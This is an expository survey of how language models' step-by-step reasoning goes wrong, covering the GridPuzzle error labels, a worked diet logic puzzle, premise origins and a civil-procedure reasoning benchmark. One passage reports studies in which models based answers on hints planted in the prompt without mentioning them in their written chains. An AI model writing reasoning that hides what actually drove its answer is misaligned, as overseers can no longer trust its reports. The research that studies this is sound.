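# Where wrong premises come from in multi-step reasoning by language models, and how errors pass from step to step

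## Premises, conclusions and steps in a model's written reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the user's question and what the model has written so far in reply. On problems that take several inferences, models often do better when they write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the text into a query (the question and any accompanying documents), a reasoning trace and an answer.

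A model's earlier sentences are part of the input for its later ones, so a mistake in one sentence can cause mistakes in the sentences that follow. Suppose a word problem mentions 15 apples and the model writes 50. Every later sum may be added correctly and still give the wrong answer. To correct the reasoning, one has to know where the 50 came from, which checking the sums won't show. The model might have miscopied the problem, miscalculated the number two sentences earlier, assumed it, or made it up.

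Chains have also become much longer. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers have trained to reason at length, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the pioneer. Extended chains and self-checking emerged from this kind of training. But DeepSeek's developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and led to unstructured text in a mixture of languages, so they first trained the model on worked examples. This combination is now usual. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain with a false premise earns the full reward if its answer is correct.

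### Cutting a chain into steps

A *step* is one unit of a chain, usually a sentence, that contains a statement or an inference. In "John had 20 apples and gave away 5, so he has 15", the statement after "so" is the *conclusion*, and the two statements it relies on are its *premises*.

The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. Splitting at full stops or blank lines is easy, but Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a chain's layout depends heavily on the model's training data, so the resulting steps can vary considerably in size. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) splits wherever a word such as "Therefore", "However" or "Finally" signals a shift in the reasoning, and merges fragments of under 100 characters. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats a sentence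 as one step unless its clauses have different functions. It would split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan. *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues, 2024) splits at sentences and allows each sentence at most one premise and one conclusion, to simplify the search for errors.

These choices affect which statements count as premises. When each sentence is a step, an intermediate result becomes the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next, but when a whole paragraph is one step, that result never appears as a premise. The one-premise rule also does not fit many ordinary inferences, which need two or three statements at once.

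Many steps in a model's written reasoning don't infer anything. *ReasoningFlow* has eight labels for what a step does, and four of them directly concern where premises come from. A "restatement" repeats the problem or an earlier step. A "fact" states general knowledge that the model learned in training, such as a physical law. "Reasoning" derives something new from earlier steps, and an "assumption" is a premise that the model marks as not necessarily true. The other labels cover plans, examples, comments on earlier steps, and answers. Human annotators who independently labelled 31 chains agreed closely on these categories (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so readers can tell the categories apart.

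### A puzzle and its correct solution

One puzzle from GridPuzzle, the benchmark that Tyagi and colleagues built, is small enough to solve in full. Four friends, Raymond, Stuart, Tom and Wesley, each followed a different diet for three months. The diets were caveman, dairy-free, gluten-free and vegan. The friends lost 3, 5, 7 and 9 pounds, and no two of them lost the same amount. The task is to match names, diets and pounds from five clues:

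1. Stuart lost 4 pounds more than the vegan dieter.
2. The gluten-free dieter lost 2 pounds more than Raymond.
3. Stuart lost 7 pounds.
4. Whoever lost 7 pounds is either Raymond or the caveman dieter.
5. Wesley lost 5 pounds.

Stuart lost 7, so the vegan dieter lost 3, and since Stuart is not Raymond, Stuart must be the caveman dieter. Clue 2 takes more thought. Stuart and Wesley lost 7 and 5, so Raymond lost either 3 or 9. If Raymond had lost 9, the gluten-free dieter would have lost 11, and nobody did. So Raymond lost 3, and the gluten-free dieter, who lost 5, is Wesley.

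The table shows the whole solution and sorts each step's premises by origin, using two terms from Tyagi and colleagues. A *borrowed* premise comes directly from the problem statement, while a *derived* premise is the conclusion of an earlier step.

| Step | Conclusion | Borrowed premises | Derived premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vegan dieter lost 3 | Clues 1 and 3 | None |
| 2 | Stuart is the caveman dieter | Clues 3 and 4 | None |
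| 3 | Raymond lost 3 or 9 | Clues 3 and 5; the list of weights; no repeats | None |
| 4 | Raymond lost 3 | Clue 2; the list of weights | Raymond lost 3 or 9 (step 3) |
| 5 | The gluten-free dieter lost 5 | Clue 2 | Raymond lost 3 (step 4) |
| 6 | Wesley is the gluten-free dieter | Clue 5; no repeats | The gluten-free dieter lost 5 (step 5) |
| 7 | Raymond is the vegan dieter | No repeats | The vegan dieter lost 3 (step 1); Raymond lost 3 (step 4) |
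| 8 | Tom lost 9 | Clues 3 and 5; the list of weights; no repeats | Raymond lost 3 (step 4) |
| 9 | Tom is the dairy-free dieter | The list of diets; no repeats | Stuart is caveman (step 2); Wesley is gluten-free (step 6); Raymond is vegan (step 7) |

The same statement can be the conclusion of one step and a premise of later steps. For example, "Raymond lost 3" is the conclusion of step 4 and a premise of steps 5, 7 and 8. All five conclusions from step 5 onwards depend on it, directly or through another step. A solver who gets step 4 wrong has no good grounds for any of them, though some may still be true by luck.

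### Truth, validity and soundness

A step can go wrong because a premise is false, or because the conclusion does not follow from the premises, whether or not they are true. Logicians call a step *valid* if its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were. A step is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true.

The diet puzzle supplies an example of each mismatch. Take a true premise with a conclusion that does not follow:

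> Wesley lost 5 pounds.
> So Wesley is on the dairy-free diet.

The premise is simply clue 5. Nothing in it settles Wesley's diet, and the conclusion is false. An invalid step can also land on the truth:

> Stuart lost 7 pounds.
> So Tom lost 9 pounds.

Both lines are true, but for all the premise shows, Tom might have lost 3. Anyone who merely compared the two lines with the answer key would find nothing wrong. Now a valid step with a false premise:

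> Raymond lost 7 pounds, and the gluten-free dieter lost 2 more than Raymond.
> So the gluten-free dieter lost 9 pounds.

The arithmetic is fine. The conclusion is false because Raymond lost 3. The case that people find oddest is a valid step that takes a false premise to a true conclusion:

> Wesley is on the caveman diet.
> So Wesley is not on the vegan diet.

Wesley is on the gluten-free diet, so the premise is false. Each person has one diet, so the conclusion follows, and it is also true.

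A valid inference from true premises cannot produce a false conclusion, so if a conclusion is false, a premise is false, the inference is invalid, or both. A model can still reach a true conclusion from false premises or by an invalid inference, so grading only its answers can miss faulty reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite results from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, in which the rate of invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

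Researchers on language models do not always use terms such as "validity" as logicians do. Lee and Hockenmaier define a valid step as one that contains no errors. They note that some authors check whether earlier steps entail the step, while others check whether it is correct, for instance as a calculation. They separate validity from "groundedness", which is agreement with the information in the query. In their example, the false statement that Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the query gives the date as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes validity as whether a chain is "a sound line of reasoning", which merges validity with soundness, two properties that logicians separate. So when a paper reports a share of "invalid" steps, some of those steps may contain a good inference from a bad premise. The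 logicians' narrower sense is more useful for tracing errors to their origin because it distinguishes bad inferences from bad premises.

### Which step rests on which

A step in a chain may depend on much earlier statements rather than the ones just before it. In the puzzle, step 7 (Raymond is vegan) depends on the result of step 1, not on steps 5 and 6. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it turns the chain into a graph. Every arrow runs from an earlier statement to a later one, so the graph has no loops and is called a directed acyclic graph.

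*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs for solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, linking each step to the smallest set of earlier statements that is enough to check it. The chains averaged 7.30 steps and 10.42 links, and the longest path of dependence averaged 6.02. Most steps in a typical chain therefore lie along one line, with a few extra links that skip over intermediate steps. Reasoning models can produce far longer chains. In *ReasoningFlow*, the model QwQ-32B averaged 455.6 steps on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 29.2 on debating questions. Across all the models and tasks, steps averaged between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links, so even in a very long chain a step usually rests on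 one or two statements.

Some researchers have represented chains as trees, in which a step can branch into several continuations but has only one parent. Step 9 of the puzzle does not fit in a tree because it follows from three separate conclusions. A graph allows a step to have several parents. Banfi and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training a classifier to predict whether a chain's final answer was right from the chain's structure alone, with the text removed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the graph version was correct 64.8% to 70.5% of the time, depending on which model had written the chains. It beat the tree version by about two percentage points, a modest gain that appeared for all three models.

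A step may depend on a premise from much earlier in the reasoning. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) works through a small logic problem in which the conclusion that Fiona is nice depends on the fact, several inferences earlier, that Fiona is green. An analysis of only neighbouring steps would miss that link. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), the labelling task is to list the earlier sentences that each sentence uses, and the instructions include an explicit warning not to forget the distant ones.

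Measurements of the models themselves show more local influence between steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures how far suppressing one unit of a chain shifts the model's predictions for later units. The shift passed a small threshold for more than 91% of adjacent pairs, but for only 17% to 26% of pairs eleven or more units apart, depending on the model's training. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for QwQ-32B and found that measured influence predicted the links in the text little better than picking the nearest few steps. These results could mean either that distant premises act mostly through the steps in between or that the model's processing does not follow the structure of the written reasoning.

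### Written reasoning and inner computation

Independent evidence gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models based their answers on a hint planted in the prompt but never mentioned it in their chains. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before the written chain revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. On hard questions that took several inferences, they found signs of genuine reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more faithful in this respect than ordinary ones, though far from perfectly so. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that consistency alone cannot distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from a justification after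 the fact. A classification of premises therefore describes only what the model wrote. Calling a premise borrowed or derived describes how its content relates to the text above it, but does not identify the computation that produced it.

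## The GridPuzzle classification: two origins and six faults

The terms "borrowed" and "derived" come from a classification that Tyagi and colleagues made in 2024 by reading models' solutions to logic grid puzzles. They wanted to find the sentence where a chain goes wrong and explain why, including where a wrong premise came from. But some of their definitions conflict, which affects what their counts mean.

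### How the labels came about

The GridPuzzle benchmark has 274 puzzles from the website Puzzle Baron. The smallest have three categories of four options, like the diet puzzle, and the largest have four categories of six. There are 60 puzzles in each of the four smaller sizes and 34 in the largest. The April 2024 versions of five models attempted every puzzle: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro, and two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Each model was prompted for a step-by-step solution and a completed table. An answer was correct only if every cell in the table matched the *gold solution*, the known correct answer.

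The researchers built their error types from the models' reasoning chains. They read 30 chains (five models on six puzzles), sorted the mistakes, then read 30 more and revised the types. They stopped at 150 chains, when no new type appeared. Five annotators followed a guideline of 12 rules and cross-checked the labels. GPT-4o then labelled all 1,370 chains, with the puzzle, the gold solution and a worked example in its prompt. On a sample of 20 chains that people had also labelled, it agreed with the human labels on about 86% of steps.

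A list that grows this way will fit the mistakes it came from, but its types may overlap.

### Premise faults and conclusion faults

Every sentence gets one of five broad labels. Four of them combine a right or wrong premise with a right or wrong conclusion, premise first: RR, RW, WR and WW. The fifth, NC ("no conclusion"), is for sentences that only repeat a clue or an earlier result. A wrong premise also gets a number:

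| Number | Fault | Source of the premise | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucination | The clues | Information from the clues is distorted or made up |
| 2 | Incomplete information | The clues | The clue is quoted correctly but is not enough for the conclusion |
| 3 | Assumption | The clues | Not given in the clues, though often related to one ("Let's assume...") |
| 4 | Error propagation | Derived | The premise is an earlier wrong conclusion |
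| 5 | Incomplete information | Derived | The derived premise is not enough for the conclusion |
| 6 | Wrong assumption | Derived | The model says that it is assuming the premise, but has derived it incorrectly |

The classification gives each wrong conclusion one of three letters. *b* (error propagation) means that the conclusion is wrong only because the premise is. *c* (wrong elimination) means that the model did not rule out all the options that do not fit, a typical mistake in grid puzzles. All other wrong conclusions get *a* (wrong reasoning).

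In a step labelled 4b, the model reasons correctly from a false earlier result. This is an *inherited error*. In a 4a step, the model starts from a false earlier result and also reasons badly, so the step contains a *native error*, one made in the step itself.

### GPT-4's wrong chain on the diet puzzle

Tyagi and colleagues print one chain with the annotators' labels, GPT-4's attempt at the diet puzzle. The model matched all four people with the right weights but swapped two diets, giving Wesley dairy-free and Tom gluten-free. The last column below gives the label that the written rules seem to require. The most important is rule 8, which counts a premise or conclusion as wrong only if it violates the gold solution.

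| Sentence | Content | Annotators' label | Label under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stuart lost 7 (clue 3) | RR | NC |
| 2 | The vegan dieter lost 3 | RR | RR |
| 3 | Stuart is the caveman dieter or is Raymond | RR | RR |
| 4 | Stuart is the caveman dieter | RR | RR |
| 5 | The gluten-free dieter lost 2 more than Raymond (clue 2) | RR | NC |
| 6 | The gluten-free dieter lost 9 and Raymond lost 7 | RW-c | RW-c |
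| 7 | Stuart is not Raymond, so clue 2 needs another look later | RR | NC |
| 8 | Wesley lost 5 (clue 5) | RR | NC |
| 9 | Tom lost 9 | WR-2 | RR |
| 10 | Tom is the gluten-free dieter | RW-c | WW-4b |
| 11 | The vegan dieter lost 3 and has no name yet | RR | NC |
| 12 | Raymond lost 3 and is the vegan dieter | WW-4b | WR-4 |

Five of the disagreements are minor. Sentences 1, 5 and 8 repeat clues, sentence 11 repeats sentence 2, and sentence 7 postpones a clue. None of them infers anything new about the puzzle, so NC fits better than RR. GPT-4o gave NC to an almost identical sentence about clue 3 in another chain. The choice of label doesn't affect the number of errors, but it changes the share of RR steps, which the researchers read as a sign of reasoning ability.

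Sentence 6 is labeled correctly because its premises are true and its conclusion is false, owing to an elimination error. The pairs of weights that differ by two pounds are 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 7 and 9. Stuart, the caveman dieter, has the 7, so only the first pair is available to Raymond and the gluten-free dieter. The model wrote that it was leaving out the 7 but then chose a pair that contains it.

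Sentence 9 is harder. The model lists Wesley's 5 pounds, Stuart's 7 and the vegan dieter's 3, and concludes that Tom, as the only person left, lost 9. The three facts and the conclusion are true, but Tom is not the only person left. Raymond has no weight yet either, and the listed facts don't settle which of the two lost 3. The annotators were right to see a gap, and their label for it (a wrong premise, with incomplete information from the clues) describes it fairly well. Under rule 8, though, none of the listed premises is wrong, and the vegan dieter's 3 pounds comes from the conclusion of sentence 2 rather than from the clues.

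In sentence 10 the model gives several premises, including the false one that dairy-free is the only diet left for Wesley. The guideline allows one premise per sentence, and the annotators must have chosen a true one. The false premise probably comes from sentence 6, where the model concludes that the gluten-free dieter lost 9 pounds. It validly follows from that result that Wesley, who lost 5, can only be dairy-free, and that Tom, who lost 9, is the gluten-free dieter. On this reading, the chain has one native error about the diets, which two later sentences inherit, whereas the annotators labeled two separate failures of elimination. The connection is likely but not certain, because the model never cites the 9-pound result again.

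The label on the last sentence is wrong. Under the annotators' own rule, it should be WR-4, because the premises about Wesley's and Tom's diets are false but the conclusion, that Raymond lost 3 pounds on the vegan diet, matches the gold solution. The false premises only swap the dairy-free and gluten-free diets between Wesley and Tom, so the vegan diet is still the one left for Raymond.

So three of the four labels that mark an error are doubtful, in a chain that the researchers chose as an illustration. One chain is not enough to estimate the labeling error rate for the whole dataset, but these doubts come mostly from the definitions, so careful annotators would face them too.

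### "Since Underwood is staying for 2 days"

The paper's other full example is a chain that Llama-2-13B wrote and GPT-4o labeled. Four guests stay in four different rooms for 2, 3, 4 or 5 days. According to clue 1, Underwood is in room 114. No clue directly gives the length of Underwood's stay, and the correct answer is 5 days. The model repeated clue 1, wrote "Since Underwood is staying for 2 days", added the list of possible days in brackets, and then concluded the same thing.

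GPT-4o recorded the premise as "Underwood is in room 114" and chose RW-a, bad reasoning from a true premise. But the model does not use the room in this sentence. The premise it states after "since" is the 2-day stay, which is false and appears in no clue. On this reading, the premise is a hallucination, and the inference is valid only trivially, because the conclusion repeats the premise.

The bracket could also mean that the real premise is the list of days, and that the model just took the first number on it. In that case the premise would be true and borrowed, but the reasoning would be bad. RW-a would be the right label after all, though not for the premise that GPT-4o recorded.

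The hallucination reading seems best because it judges the premise stated in the sentence. The list of days gives no reason to prefer 2 over 5, and clue 2 rules out a 2-day stay for Underwood, since the guest in room 320 stays one day fewer and nobody stays for 1 day. If GPT-4o often replaced an invented premise with the nearest true clue, it counted too few hallucinations and too many cases of bad reasoning.

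A later sentence in the same chain is much easier to label. The model has wrongly assigned the client in room 314 a stay of 4 days. Parker stays one day longer, so the model concludes that Parker stays 5 days. The addition is correct, and the result is false only because the 4 is wrong, so the sentence is a clear case of 4b.

### Where the definitions conflict

Rule 8 tests whether a premise is true, so it cannot detect a true premise that has no support. If Llama-2 had assigned Underwood 5 days instead of 2, the premise would have passed, even though it would have been just as unsupported.

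The rule can also mark good reasoning as faulty. To solve the diet puzzle, one supposes that Raymond lost 9 pounds and rules this out by contradiction. An annotator who treats "Raymond lost 9" as the premise has to call it wrong, and the step becomes WR-3, a false assumption with a right conclusion. WR-3 is the most common kind of WR step, with 97 of 135 cases. Some WR steps may be ordinary proofs by contradiction rather than the inconsistent reasoning that Tyagi and colleagues take them to show, and the counts don't separate the two.

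More recent work judges each step against the reasoning before it. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a chain into a tree of intermediate results, in which every assumption opens a branch. A program then checks whether each new result follows from the problem's rules and the results already established on that branch. The method allows false assumptions but counts a step as an error if it contradicts the assumption of its own branch. Human experts confirmed 78% of the steps that the method flagged as unsupported deductions. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic solver to check whether a deduction in a puzzle is valid, contradictory or new.

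These methods handle assumptions better but may still miss lucky guesses. A logic grid puzzle has exactly one solution, so every true cell of the table follows from the full set of clues. A solver given all the clues will therefore accept a correct guess about Underwood as a valid deduction. Catching the guess requires checking whether the statement follows from the premises the model gives for it.

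Another conflict concerns "incomplete information". By definition, a clue with label 2 is quoted correctly, so it is true. Under rule 8, a true premise is right, and annotators may choose a number only after finding the premise wrong. If everyone had followed the rules, no step would have label 2, and no step with a true derived premise would have label 5. GPT-4o used the two labels 327 times. It could have described many of those steps as bad reasoning from a right premise.

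The list also mixes two classifications, one by where a premise came from and one by what is wrong with it. Hallucinations and assumptions appear under the heading "from the clues", although by definition the clues don't contain them. Label 1 covers both clues that the model copied wrongly and statements that it made up. "Incomplete information" appears under both headings with the same definition, and assumptions appear under both with slightly different ones.

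### Origin and fault as separate questions

It is cleaner to classify the origin and the fault of each premise in a step separately. A premise's *origin* can be the problem, an earlier step, outside knowledge, an assumption, or nowhere. Its *fault*, if any, is being false, unsupported, or insufficient for the conclusion. A premise can have more than one fault. For example, Underwood's 2 days are both false and unsupported.

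| Origin | Example | Fault | GridPuzzle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Wesley lost 5, as the only ground for Wesley's diet | Insufficient | 2 |
| The problem | "Clue 3 gives Stuart's loss as 5 pounds" | False | 1 |
| An earlier step | The gluten-free dieter lost 9 | False | 4 |
| An earlier step | The vegan dieter lost 3, as a ground for Tom's 9 | Insufficient | 5 |
| Outside knowledge | 9 plus 2 is 11 | None | No label |
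| An assumption | "Suppose Raymond lost 9" | None while the model is testing it; unsupported if the model later treats it as established | 3 or 6 |
| Nowhere | Underwood is staying for 2 days | False and unsupported | 1 |

A *hallucinated premise* is one that the model states as given or known, although it has no source or contradicts its source. The miscopied clue and Underwood's 2 days are both examples. An *assumed premise* is one that the model adopts without support, whether or not the model says so. Some cases will be hard to classify, because a model that silently assumes something and a model that invents it can write the same sentence.

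Outside knowledge needs its own category because grid puzzles are unusually self-contained. A solver needs only the text of the puzzle and simple arithmetic. A legal argument or a riddle depends on facts that are in neither the question nor an earlier step, so the model has to supply them. Under GridPuzzle's definitions, such a fact would be a hallucination even if it were true, because it is "not present in clues".

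Unlike falsehood, insufficiency depends on the conclusion. "Wesley lost 5" is enough to show that Stuart didn't lose 5, but not enough to show what Wesley ate. Calling a step's premises insufficient therefore means that the step is invalid. If the conclusion is true, we can usually name the missing premise, which for sentence 9 of GPT-4's chain is that Raymond lost 3. If the premises are true and the conclusion is false, no further true premise could have made the inference sound, and "bad reasoning" is a more natural description.

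These terms make the doubtful labels easier to state. Sentence 9 has true premises that are insufficient for its true conclusion. Sentence 10 has a false derived premise. Sentence 12 has two false derived premises and a true conclusion.

### Results for the models of April 2024

The models did badly. GPT-4 solved 14 of the 274 puzzles (5.1%), including 12 of the 60 smallest. Prompting methods meant to improve reasoning hardly changed these results.

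| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (of 274) | 14 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average step correctness (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Number of steps | 5,662 | 4,295 | 4,084 | 6,491 | 4,287 |
| NC steps | 35.6% | 41.3% | 55.2% | 36.9% | 35.8% |
| RR steps | 46.7% | 33.5% | 14.1% | 28.4% | 16.6% |
| RW steps | 11.0% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 19.8% | 23.8% |
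| WW steps | 6.5% | 7.6% | 15.0% | 14.0% | 22.9% |

The WR steps, which the table leaves out, made up less than 1% for every model.

The step correctness in the second row comes from PuzzleEval, the researchers' measure. GPT-4o extracts each step's conclusions, rewrites them as pairs such as "Sam – 2015" or "Sam – not 2014", and compares the pairs with the gold solution. A step's score is the share of its pairs that are correct, and a chain's score is the average over its steps.

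A weakness of PuzzleEval is that a true "either/or" conclusion scores no more than one half, while an unsupported guess that happened to be right would score 1. In the researchers' example, the conclusion that Sam belongs to 2013 or 2015 becomes two pairs, one for each year, and at most one of them can be correct. The correct solution to the diet puzzle also contains an either/or conclusion (Raymond lost 3 or 9).

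Tyagi and colleagues explain the gap between GPT-4's score of 0.59 and its 5.1% accuracy by the position of the errors. They report that correct steps came mostly in the first half of a chain and faulty ones in the second, but give no figures. The diet chain fits this pattern, with its first error in the sixth of twelve sentences. The error rate alone could explain the low accuracy, because one misplaced cell is enough to fail a puzzle. GPT-4 wrote about 20.7 steps per puzzle, and 17.5% of its steps had a wrong conclusion. If these errors had fallen at random, only about 2% of chains would have had none.

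The researchers also published the number of steps for each combination of labels. Added up by premise fault, these give the following totals:

| Premise fault | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini | Llama 2 | Mistral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hallucination | 2 | 17 | 109 | 76 | 65 | 269 |
| 2 Incomplete, from clues | 1 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 11 | 49 |
| 3 Assumption | 12 | 12 | 6 | 52 | 22 | 104 |
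| 4 Error propagation | 320 | 262 | 306 | 773 | 832 | 2,493 |
| 5 Incomplete, derived | 34 | 27 | 155 | 20 | 42 | 278 |
| 6 Wrong assumption | 10 | 25 | 32 | 27 | 45 | 139 |
| All | 379 | 343 | 625 | 968 | 1,017 | 3,332 |

Three quarters of the wrong premises were earlier wrong conclusions. The share was highest for GPT-4 (84%) and lowest for Gemini (49%), which had more hallucinations and far more incomplete premises than the other models.

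Most wrong conclusions did not involve a wrong premise. GPT-4o found 7,493 wrong conclusions in 24,819 steps, and it judged the premise to be right in 4,296 of them (57%). The researchers name wrong reasoning and wrong elimination as the dominant errors. These are the two most common errors among steps with a right premise, with 3,528 and 759 cases, but over all steps the inherited type 4b ranks second, with 1,473. The other inherited types, 4a (747) and 4c (266), are also among the ten most frequent.

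The large differences in these counts are more trustworthy than the small ones. Error propagation would still be common unless a great many labels were wrong. But GPT-4's total of 2 hallucinations is unreliable if the labelling model could miss one as plain as Underwood's. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o rejects the conclusion that a score for UCLA is 62% on the grounds that the score is already known to be 62%.

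### Scores since 2024

Reasoning models have made these accuracy figures obsolete. The usual test is now ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles from 2×2 to 6×6, about the same range of sizes as GridPuzzle. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%, while the best non-reasoning model solved 36.2%. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (September 2025) reports 97.5% for a large Qwen3 reasoning model, 96.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 94.3% for o3, 92.7% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

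Because scores on ZebraLogic are close to the maximum, *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder set, ZebraExtreme, with 400 puzzles of up to 8×10. Working alone, open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters solved at most 1.25% of the puzzles. The low scores are partly due to a limit on output length, which gpt-oss-20b reached on every puzzle before it gave an answer. The same model solved 84.75% when it only had to translate the clues for a logic solver, which did the deductions. The comparison did not include the largest models of 2026.

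Results on related puzzles suggest rapid progress with some weak spots. In tests for *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50. Many of the October models' failures were missing answers, and most of the wrong answers broke a row, column or box rule. In a few, the model had changed a number printed in the puzzle.

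## Premises borrowed from the problem statement

A borrowed premise can reword the problem statement but not add an inference to it. "Stuart lost 7 pounds" is borrowed from clue 3 of the diet puzzle, but "Stuart did not lose 5 pounds" is derived, because it must be inferred from that clue. The problem statement includes everything the user supplies for the task, such as a legal text or a half-finished solution.

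Borrowed premises ought to be the easiest to check, since their source is in the prompt. They can still fail in four ways:

| Failure | Example | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is false and the model copies it faithfully | A skein has 364 yards of yarn. Mariah used a quarter of a skein, and also "182 yards". The model works with 182 | The question, and also the model if it could have noticed |
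| The copy is distorted | A chemical company sues Pollux, a man from California. The model writes of a contract "between two California companies" | The model |
| The words are right but misread | A defendant may move a case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The model quotes this rule, then rejects the move because the plaintiff filed in a state court | The model, unless the wording is ambiguous |
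| The copy is right but insufficient | Marla took a six-month lease in Denver, so she does not mean to stay there | The model, unless the question omits a fact that every solution needs |

The yarn problem comes from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the three legal examples come from *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025).

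The distortion and the misreading occur in the same chain. The distortion did no harm, because what mattered was that both parties came from California. The misreading is much worse, because every case that a defendant moves to federal court began in a state court, so on the model's reading nobody could ever move one. Comparing the chain with the prompt would catch the distortion but not the misreading, which appears only when the model applies the rule.

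When a problem statement contains a false premise, how much of the resulting error to attribute to the model depends on whether it could have detected the falsehood. The yarn problem contradicts itself, since a quarter of 364 is 91, and a careful reader can tell. If a problem only gave the wrong length for a skein, the model might have no way to detect it.

### Civil procedure with the law supplied

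To test legal reasoning separately from memory of the law, Mishra and colleagues used 175 multiple-choice questions from a guide to US civil procedure for law students. Each question comes with a passage on the relevant rules, precedents and exceptions, so a model should be able to take nearly every premise it needs from the passage. Five models answered all the questions, producing 875 reasoning chains with about 4,844 steps.

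The researchers call every step before the final answer a "premise". Many of these steps are inferences, so a "premise" in this study may be borrowed, derived or made up. It can have three faults:

- **Misinterpretation:** the model misreads or leaves out part of the passage, question or options. This includes applying a rule wrongly or incompletely, and drawing wrong assumptions from the text.
- **Irrelevant premise:** the step does not help to answer the question and may distract from it, even if it is true.
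- **Factual hallucination:** the step contradicts the facts of the case or has no basis in them.

These categories do not match the four failures of borrowing. Misinterpretation covers misreadings, insufficient premises and some ordinary bad inferences. Factual hallucination covers both distorted copies and invented facts.

Four students who had the textbook's answers labelled 120 chains, produced by four of the models answering the same 30 questions. In 537 steps, the students found 115 misinterpretations, but only 8 factual hallucinations and 8 irrelevant premises. The models were given the facts and the law and seldom misstated the case. Their errors were usually in interpreting or applying that material.

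GPT-4o then labelled all 875 chains. In the table, soundness means the average share of steps before the answer that have no fault, which differs from its meaning in logic. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and correctness is the share of chains with a right answer and no faulty step.

| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.737 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.417 |
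| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.607 | 0.417 | 0.217 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.493 | 0.451 | 0.137 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.623 | 0.371 | 0.131 |

About 40% of GPT-4o's right answers had at least one faulty step in the reasoning. Mishra and colleagues infer that the models often reach the right option through superficial patterns learned in training. They report that, on average, about 96% of the chains that draw a conclusion from false premises contain a misinterpretation. Almost any legal mistake fits the definition of misinterpretation, so that figure is less informative than it looks.

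The students' labels suggest that the gap between accuracy and correctness is smaller than GPT-4o measured. On the chains that both labelled, GPT-4o caught 115 of the 132 faulty steps but also flagged 44 of the 405 steps that the students passed. More than a quarter of its flags were therefore false alarms by the students' standard, and a single false alarm is enough to fail a chain. Accuracy exceeded correctness by 10 to 17 percentage points in the students' labels, depending on the model, and by 20 to 31 points in GPT-4o's labels for the same four models. The students labelled only 30 questions per model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

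### Where is Marla at home?

One of the questions concerns *domicile*, the state where a person counts as a citizen in a federal lawsuit. According to the passage, a person's domicile is the last state where they lived with the intent to remain indefinitely, meaning without intending to leave at a definite time or after a definite event. An actor from Hawaii who takes a one-year job in California therefore keeps a Hawaii domicile.

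Marla grew up in Montana and moved to Denver, Colorado, for a two-year hairstyling course, though she wasn't sure she wanted to be a stylist. If she liked the course, she would stay and then find a job in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly in Montana. If not, she would drop out and look for work, hopefully in Denver. The right answer is that she is domiciled in Colorado, because she has no definite plans to leave.

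One chain gave this answer, but GPT-4o labelled one of its steps a misinterpretation. The step calls Marla's intent "somewhat ambiguous" and then lists her plans, and GPT-4o flagged it on the grounds that those plans are open-ended, not ambiguous. The label has some merit because "ambiguous" could suggest doubt about whether Marla meets the legal test, and the step leaves out the possible job in Montana.

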